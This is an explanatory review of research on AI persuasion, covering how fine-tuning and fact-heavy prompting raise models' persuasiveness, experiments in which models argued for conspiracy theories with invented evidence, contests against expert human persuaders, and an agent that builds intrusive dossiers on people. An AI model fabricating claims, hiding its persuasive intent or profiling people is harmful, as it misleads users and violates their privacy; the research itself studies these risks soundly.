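Reward modelling added 2.3 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning had no significant effect. The abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%" refers to the small Llama's rise from 5.9 to 9.0. The large Llama gained 28%. Company models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

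With the reward model, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment, so this risk is not limited to frontier models. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who relies on companies to prevent misuse. OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and one with eight billion parameters can run on a laptop.

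But the small Llama matched GPT-4o only with the help of a reward model, which chose every reply that participants read. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Supervised fine-tuning, which produces a model that can run without such help, took the small Llama only to 6.7. So Hackenburg slightly overstated the result when he told Oxford's news office that people can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". Somebody could probably train an open-weight reward model to do the same job, but they would need tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after, and the researchers have kept theirs private to protect participants.

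The method may also be able to do better, because the reward model only compared replies written under the same persuasion strategy and so could never switch to one that suited the conversation more.

### Strategies and personal details

Each model followed one of eight strategies. The table shows results from the third experiment, which used only company models. Effects are relative to a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

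| Strategy | What the model should do | Factual claims per conversation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the others | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Pile up arguments and rebut objections | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be persuasive | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving personal story | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
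| Moral reframing | Tie the stance to the user's values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across all three experiments, the information strategy produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for door-to-door conversations, did worst.

A chatbot may be bad at listening and storytelling, so these results don't show that the techniques themselves are poor ways to persuade. The researchers suggest that people may see AI as less empathetic. The storytelling instructions told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so it had to invent a person, and some participants may have noticed. Deep canvassing also takes up several turns with questions, a large share of a conversation that lasts about seven.

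Personal details made little difference to persuasion. The researchers gave the model a participant's initial rating and written explanation, and they also trained models and reward models on this information plus nine facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added as much as 1 point.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot with a short political profile of someone can find the one argument that works on them. It is weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because a chatbot without the profile can still respond to what the user writes. The researchers also did not test richer data, such as years of private messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider findings on personalisation as conflicting, and cites a 2024 study in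 which messages a model tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

To estimate how persuasive someone could make a model by combining these factors, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially opposed the stance, it was 26.1 points.

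### Conversation, written messages and the month after

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o shifted it by 2.9 points more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation shifted it by 3.6 points more.

However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on other experiments in which neither conversation nor customised messages did better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample than earlier studies that found no difference, so they were better able to detect one. Their comparison doesn't show why conversation was more persuasive, though, because nine minutes of conversation contains far more material than a 200-word message.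 A longer message might have narrowed the gap.

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the effect of the first conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. For a second conversation, on a different issue, 42% of the effect remained. That is a lot to remain after one short chat, particularly since participants had learned straight afterwards that the chatbot was designed to persuade them.

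The written message's effect lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0, almost level with the conversation's. The researchers correctly present the follow-up as evidence that conversation changes attitudes durably, but the same figures suggest that its advantage over a written message had almost disappeared within a month. A leaflet might therefore work nearly as well for changing votes in a distant election, though conversation would still help someone seeking a signature or a payment today.

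### Why facts seem to work

Hackenburg and colleagues think the most persuasive models succeeded by making many factual claims. They used GPT-4o to extract every checkable statement from 668,823 messages. On average across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the study, made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information strategy and fewer than 10 under the others. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions and 75% among company models.

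A companion study of voters in three countries had a similar result. According to its abstract, which appears in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

This account has gaps. The researchers randomly assigned strategies but not numbers of claims, and a strategy changes many things about a conversation at once. The norms strategy produced about as many claims as debate and nearly three times as many as the basic instruction, yet it was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Claims about what other people think are apparently less persuasive than claims about the policy.

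The number of claims doesn't explain the effect of reward modelling very well either. Reward modelling added about 1.2 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain roughly 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain in persuasion. The reward model must mostly have been selecting for something else, perhaps better claims or better presentation. The number of claims is therefore a useful predictor of persuasion, but not a full explanation.

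If presenting many facts explains a large part of a model's persuasiveness, AI has an advantage over people, who can't recall 25 relevant facts in nine minutes. The researchers predicted that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, and later tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate. That threshold is lenient, since a claim that is only slightly more right than wrong passes.

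To check the method, two professional fact-checkers examined 198 messages. Their average accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The fact-checkers' own scores correlated with each other at only 0.67, so the model agreed with them about as well as anyone could expect. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method works on the other models.

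Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose:

- Under the information strategy, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% under other strategies.
- That version made 12.5 points fewer accurate claims than the less persuasive version from August 2024.
- Reward modelling lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which did not make the models more persuasive, raised their accuracy by 4.9 points.

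In the 500 conversations that combined the best features, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

False claims could be persuasive in themselves, because a model can invent statistics that suit its argument. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that they could instead be a by-product of having to keep producing facts, since a model may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

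The evidence favours the by-product explanation. When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less persuasive. The researchers also told Llama 3.1-405B to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information strategy. This second test is weak evidence about how well lying works, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

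### When the conclusion itself is false

Conspiracy theories are a better test than policy questions of how well a model persuades people when the facts are mostly against it. Most policy questions have true evidence on both sides, so a model can argue for or against net zero, for example, with real figures.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The four experiments had 3,996 participants, and an automated fact-check classified 91% of their theories as false.

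The experiments had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found essentially no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic. The results are therefore before-and-after changes. Participants also started near the middle of the scale, with room to move either way, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those from Britain.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It complied with the request to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time and raised belief by 11.9 points.

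Arguing for the truth did produce large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. And when a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, reducing belief by 11.0 points.

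The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did as it was told but had only 64% of its former effect. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the model's failure to comply, but judging by their figures, slightly over half of it came from weaker arguments.

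This result narrows the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Requiring accuracy made the model much less persuasive when it argued for something false, and only slightly less persuasive when it argued for something true. Hackenburg and colleagues were right that models trained or prompted to persuade tend to become less accurate, but a developer can insist on accuracy without making a model worse at defending a well-supported view.

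The instruction is also an incomplete safeguard. Even the honest version raised belief by 4.6 points, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Fact-checking each claim separately will not detect this.

### Newer models

The most advanced models in the British experiments were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so the scores show how persuasive models were in early 2025. The comparisons between methods will probably remain accurate for longer than the scores. Researchers have also tested several later models.

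*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused one of AISI's persuasion prompts and 60 of its stances with a newer model. The newer model made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in AISI's experiments. The lower figure averages over all eight strategies and includes some very weak models, so the comparison may exaggerate the change. The same researchers found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is trying to persuade them. This is relevant because AISI had instructed its models to hide that intent.

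In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation about universal basic income moved people by 0.36 standard deviations against their initial view. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, this shift would be about 11 points, close to the best scores of 2025.

In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and allowed them all to invent evidence. When asked to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0, because it argued against the theory in most conversations and refused to take part in many of the others. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such requests, but most leading developers had not done so by early 2026.

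The participants in that experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would publicly post in its favour by 24 points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with the models that had raised private belief by 20 points or more, so people seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they come to believe.

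Among the three models that complied, fact-checking software rated 89% of Gemini's claims for the conspiracy theories false, 82% of Grok's and 41% of Claude's. Claude raised belief the most, despite having the lowest share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits AISI's finding that false claims aren't what makes a model persuasive.

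## AI compared with people at persuading and at reading others

The persuasion experiments described so far compared chatbots with each other, with written messages or with a control group, so they don't show whether chatbots are more persuasive than people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites early evidence on this question, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

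More recent comparisons found that chatbots could match or beat crowd workers, people who do small online jobs for pay. But crowd workers have no particular training in argument, so a chatbot that beats them might still lose to a professional. Hackenburg and seven colleagues at AISI, Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics recruited stronger opponents, including world champion debaters, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

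Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations. The experiments tested persuasion on 6,923 participants, and another 295 people served as the human persuaders. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, putting their plans on a public registry before collecting any data, so they couldn't quietly choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

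### How the contest worked

In the three experiments on opinions, each participant rated one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. Software then randomly connected them in real time to a human persuader or an AI model, without telling them which. The two sides took strict turns, up to a maximum of ten, and participants could leave after two. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the stance again. The effects below are relative to a control group that had a non-political chat with GPT-4o.

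The software blocked copying and pasting, so human persuaders couldn't paste in a chatbot's answers. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. The AI persuaders included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two versions of Claude Opus. All of them followed the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in AISI's 2025 study.

### The human persuaders

The team started with 132 random laypeople, a sample of Prolific workers representative of the British population. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth got an extra £10. They had no notice, practice or time to prepare.

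To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people in 9,475 conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. These selected laypeople earned £24 an hour, had four days' notice and had practised for about three hours in the tournament. They competed for four prizes of between £250 and £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone exactly as persuasive as the AI would have averaged a £15 bonus, but the selected laypeople averaged about £8.

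The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions, and they had competed for nine years on average. They voted on which policy stances everyone would argue. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of research at £30 an hour, and had five practice conversations each. They could win the same prizes and bonuses as the selected laypeople.

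Debating champions are good at winning arguments in front of judges, which may not be the same as changing a stranger's mind. So the team also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm for a separate experiment. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same four prizes, but got no bonus per conversation.

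The table gives the results, including those of 43 debaters who came back for coaching. The figures are percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
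| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, although better pay and more practice may explain part of that. People with years of canvassing experience had no visible advantage over those who had won an online tournament. Canvassers presumably work mostly by speaking to people, so they may not have been able to use what they know in a contest where they had to type.

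AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the team examined. The lead was largest among people who initially opposed the stance. Of these people, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the class of persuader.

An average can hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated a score for each persuader. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. A typical debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical model pulled each score towards the average for that persuader's class. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 scores (coached debaters each had two) were significantly above the AI's. But if every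 persuader had been as good as the AI, about 16 scores would have been significantly higher by chance. The data can't rule out that one debater in the sample was as good as the AI, but they provide no evidence of it.

### Coaching the debaters

The second experiment addressed a possible source of unfairness in the contest. AISI already knew from its 2025 study which instructions make a model persuasive, and the debaters did not. The researchers gave the 43 returning debaters a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could read the AI's instructions and practise against it. They could also review their own transcripts, see how far each conversation had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

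After two four-hour sessions with the tool, the debaters tried again on the same issues. Their style had moved closer to the AI's, with messages 19% longer and 54% more checkable factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, and the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero.

The table makes coaching look even less useful than it may have been. The 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters uses the AI's average from all three experiments on opinions. Against the AI in the debaters' own experiment, the gap was 6.0 points (4.6 to 7.4), so the gap shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points with coaching. Part of that change is probably due to differences between the two experiments, since the debaters' measured improvement was smaller than the change in the gap.

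Eight hours is also a short course for debaters with nine years of habits. It is enough to show that they weren't losing because they lacked a simple trick they could copy, but not to show what someone could achieve after a year of practising with the same tool.

### Slowing the AI down

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI started to answer in under a second and wrote 294 words. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI limited to roughly human length and speed. Its instructions limited the length of its replies, and the software delayed each one by a random time averaging 92 seconds.

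Length was harder to control than speed, because some models kept overshooting a word limit and others kept undershooting it. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 halfway through the experiment. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. If it averages 42 words from then on, its overall average will be 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds, and the coached debaters averaged 59 words and 110 seconds.

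Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5) less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

This is the most informative result in the study, because the researchers assigned the limits at random. In the 2025 experiments, the link between factual claims and persuasion was largely a correlation. Here, when the team limited how much the AI could write and how fast, its whole advantage over the best human group disappeared. The models didn't seem to be better than champion debaters at judging which words would persuade people.

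An AI that ties with coached champions is still remarkably skilled. The experiment explains where the AI's advantage comes from, but people who use AI to persuade have no reason to slow it down, so the advantage would remain unless a platform limited the AI's speed.

### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers think speed and length help because they let a model fit more facts into the conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Participants' ratings of their partner fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, the scores for argument strength and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while those for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by between 6 and 7. The slowed AI also seemed more human to participants.

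Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. It predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. It also predicted persuasion among the human groups alone, which suggests that providing more facts helps both people and AI persuade.

However, the tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made roughly 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. It also had longer conversations, averaging 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per message gives about 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for the debaters. The limits made the AI's messages similar to a person's but did not equalise the amount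 of text or information in a whole conversation.

So the debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim. The researchers' own statistics slightly support this. At an equal number of claims, people were 1.4 points ahead of AI when the slowed AI was included, with an interval that just reaches zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Without the slowed AI, people were 0.9 points behind (−3.0 to 1.1 for people's lead). Neither difference is statistically significant, but a champion debater may well choose or present facts better and still lose to an opponent that uses eight times as many.

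The experiment also changed speed and length together. It had no AI that wrote long messages slowly or short ones instantly, so it can't show which limit made the AI less persuasive. Participants might have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for an answer, but this looks less likely because conversations with the slowed AI lasted almost as many turns as those with the fast one (6.4 and 6.5).

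It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* does not settle which explanation is right. The answer affects how worried to be, because people who change their minds after finding a good argument are reasoning well, while people impressed by a long list are easy to exploit.

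Participants seem to have been unable to notice differences in accuracy between persuaders. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

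This bears on who would benefit from persuasive AI. A small charity could use it to argue its case as well as a rival with a large staff, and citizens could learn more from a well-informed chatbot than from ordinary campaign material, which is often selective or misleading itself. But governments and large companies may get the best systems first, and even if everyone has access, developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. The researchers raise these possibilities without saying which they expect. They also argue that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models, which seems right given that participants couldn't spot false claims.

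### Asking for real money

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's lead would carry over from ratings on a scale to a decision about donating money. This was uncertain because, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, conversations packed with information had been less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions.

The team worked with the canvassing firm AppcoUK and chose Save the Children as a cause that suited its staff. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers took part, again paid £140 an hour with the chance of a prize. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked by text to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes. They could then give any part of the £1 to the charity.

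Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in the earlier study of political action. Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average (16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). More people gave something after talking to Claude, but most of the advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

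The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The averages imply this, but the multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from under 2 pence to nearly 12. The difference in pence between the two is much better established.

Participants also rated their partner on seven tactics that might lead to a donation, such as helping them form a specific plan to act or building up their commitment step by step. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, including empathy. But the researchers point out that people who have just been persuaded may rate everything highly, so the ratings don't show which tactics worked.

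This experiment had no slowed-down AI, so the explanation based on speed and length rests on the experiments about opinions. Claude may have won here for some other reason. Claude also had instructions chosen from a previous experiment, while the canvassers relied on what they knew from the job. That is a fair test of a professional, but it doesn't separate the model's skill from the researchers' choice of strategy.

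### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

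About 14% of AI's persuasive effect remained after a typical gap of ten months, compared with more than a third after one month in the 2025 study. The two studies used different models and issues, so their figures can't be treated as points on a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the effect of one conversation fades within a year.

Some participants might have changed their ratings only to please the researchers, but the small effect that remained after ten months counts against this, since it is hard to see why they would still be doing so. The researchers also considered whether AI's long, quick messages leave people no time to think of objections. If so, AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. It did not, although the human effect was so small by the end that the comparison is rough. The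 team preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

When participants in the fourth experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This may not matter to a fundraiser, since the charity already has the earlier donations.

### Limits of the contest

Many participants took part several times, but AI's lead also held in their first session. All of them had chosen to take part in online studies, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

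The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the study doesn't show how well people persuade those they know, as when a doctor messages a patient or a friend asks for a favour. Much everyday persuasion is of this kind, and trust may matter more there than a supply of facts. The study also didn't cover speech or video, where a person's voice, face and standing might help. Human persuaders could also have been faster without the ban on pasting. A real campaigner who answers the same questions every day would keep a file of good replies, which would give them some of the AI's speed.

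None of this undermines the main finding, which is about typed conversations between strangers. The finding does not establish that AI's advantage in those conversations has much effect outside a paid study, and Tadepalli argues that it has had little. The donation is also a weak test of costly behaviour, since participants could lose at most the £1 the researchers had just given them.

### A game about hidden facts

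The AI Security Institute has studied the ability to read others separately from persuasion, using the guessing game from its 2025 agenda. In the game, a detective questions a target who may be lying about a personal fact.

In its December 2026 review, AISI reports results from 5,060 of these conversations and 35 AI models. People were right 53% of the time. The best ordinary models were right about 57% of the time, and open-weight models that AISI had fine-tuned for the task were right up to 74% of the time.

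In the version of the game in AISI's agenda, the hidden fact was the target's gender. With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. People got only 3 more answers right in every 100 than guessing would, the best ordinary models got 7 more, and the fine-tuned models got up to 24 more.

The difference between 53% and 57% is small but probably real. If each model judged all 5,060 conversations, its score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Picking the best of 35 models exaggerates the result a little, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. But if every model were no better than people, the highest score would probably be only about 54.5%.

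The fine-tuned models' score shows that the transcripts contain many more clues than people or ordinary models use. These clues need not be signs of lying, since a model could guess someone's gender from their spelling, word choice or the hobbies they mention without detecting the lie. It might also learn how people behave in this game, where they have been told to lie about something unimportant to them and have little to lose. A fraud suspect with a rehearsed story might give away less, or might be more nervous and give away more.

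As with persuasion, extra training greatly improved open-weight models, and here it took them well past the best ordinary models. Anyone repeating this would need thousands of conversations in which they already knew the truth. A company that interviews many job applicants or insurance customers might have them.

### Whether AI is superhuman at finding out secrets

A year earlier, Gausen had made the stronger claim that AI systems are "superhuman in the ability to extract secret information from users". The evidence came from 16,000 people who played social deduction games, in which players try to work out what the others are hiding. The researchers gave players an incentive to withhold their information if their partner was an AI.

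Both results favour AI over people, but they concern different skills. The models in the 2026 test judged transcripts of finished conversations. A model trying to extract a secret has to ask the right questions, keep the other person talking and, in this case, presumably avoid seeming like an AI. That last requirement may be why Gausen counted the game as a test of deception, which otherwise seems an odd label for getting information out of someone.

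A model could be excellent at extracting information from people and still be poor at telling whether their answers are true, just as an interviewer can get people to confide in them without being good at spotting lies. Gausen's claim about extraction could therefore be correct even though the best ordinary models were wrong 43% of the time in the later test.

Still, "superhuman" suggests a large gap, and Gausen's talk included no scores for either side. In the 2026 test, people did barely better than chance, so a model could beat them and still be useless in practice. Outperforming an average player is also easier than outperforming an experienced interviewer, and AISI did test against experts on persuasion. The evidence supports the modest claim that ordinary models are slightly better than people at reading hidden facts from a conversation, and that specially trained models are much better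 at this particular game.

### Using what another person thinks

Outside AISI, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tests the related ability to find out what someone is thinking and use it to persuade them. In its first experiment, both people and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, tried to steer a target towards a particular choice. The target was a computer program, so charm and pressure had no effect. A persuader acting at random would have succeeded 10% of the time.

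When the persuaders could see the target's state of mind, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find it out themselves, people succeeded 29% of the time and o3 only 6%. An older OpenAI model, o1, had shown the same pattern.

o3 was very good at using knowledge about the target but failed to obtain it, while people did about equally well whether they were given the knowledge or had to obtain it themselves. This is nearly the opposite of what most readers would expect from the word "superhuman". However, newer models may have improved, and the target was a program, which may not respond as a person would.

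A model doesn't seem to need much insight into a person to change their mind, at least about policy, where general facts are relevant to nearly everyone. In AISI's 2025 study, giving a model personal details about participants made it only slightly more persuasive, and asking and listening before arguing was the least effective strategy. In the contest with experts, AI won by supplying more material than a person can type.

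### Finding facts without a conversation

A model can also learn private information about someone without questioning them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that searches public online sources and writes a dossier on a named person. They tested it by asking it intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers. The agent did as well as professional investigators, at one eighteenth of the cost.

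The volunteers also read dossiers about themselves, which they rated as highly accurate. Their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work. Some findings required deduction as well as search. The agent deduced one man's home address from his email domain, which was an abbreviation of the street name and house number. It worked out that another volunteer's relationship had begun before the previous one ended, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity they had "thought was well hidden". It also guessed the addresses of unlisted web pages and inferred a time zone from the timestamps on someone's code.

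Such discoveries were occasional, and the volunteers may have left more traces online than most people do. But learning a secret from online traces is much more practical than the detective game, because the target can't lie or end the conversation. Paleka and colleagues argue that the cost of an investigation used to protect the average person, because investigating them was never worth the time.

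Such a dossier also contains much more than the short profiles that AISI gave its persuasive models in 2025. Knowing someone's age may do little to help a chatbot argue about net zero. A fraudster who knows about a hidden relative or an affair doesn't need to win a policy argument, so AISI's small estimate of personalisation's effect shouldn't be taken as a guide to how useful that knowledge would be.

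## Emotional reliance on AI and following its advice

Most of AISI's persuasion experiments ended after one conversation. Emotional reliance develops over weeks or months, so the institute has studied it through surveys, posts on a forum for users of a companion app, and a trial in which people talked to a model every weekday for a month. In a separate trial, AISI tested whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice and whether they are better off for it.

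### How many people turn to AI for comfort

In a survey of 2,028 UK adults, the AI Security Institute found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used apps built for companionship.

The daily figure of 4% is more relevant to reliance than the 33%, which includes anyone who complained to a chatbot about a bad day once in the year. Only about 80 people reported daily use, but 4% of British adults would be roughly two million people. Even daily use doesn't prove reliance, because frequency doesn't show how hard people would find it to stop.

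The questions came from the sign-up survey for the month-long trial that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but people who dislike chatbots are unlikely to volunteer to talk to one for a month, so the true figures for spring 2025 were probably somewhat lower. They may have risen since. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, cites a more recent American poll in which 27% of adults used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

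Most respondents to *Should AI systems behave like people?*, a survey the UK AI Security Institute published in September 2024, wanted AI systems to avoid expressing emotions. People can hold that view in principle and still enjoy a friendly chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classed 56% of their participants as enthusiasts about humanlike AI and 44% as sceptics.

### What users write when a companion disappears

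AISI also looked at how users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, react when they lose access. Their Reddit forum has about 2.5 million members and normally gets about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many people who posted during outages described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some wrote about lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

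These posts, which people wrote in the moment and without a researcher's leading questions, show that such reactions exist but not how common they are. A thousand posts in an hour, even if each came from a different person, would represent one member in 2,500. Members who weren't bothered and did something else didn't post. Some who wrote about withdrawal were presumably joking, and an outage at a bank or a popular game would also fill a forum with complaints.

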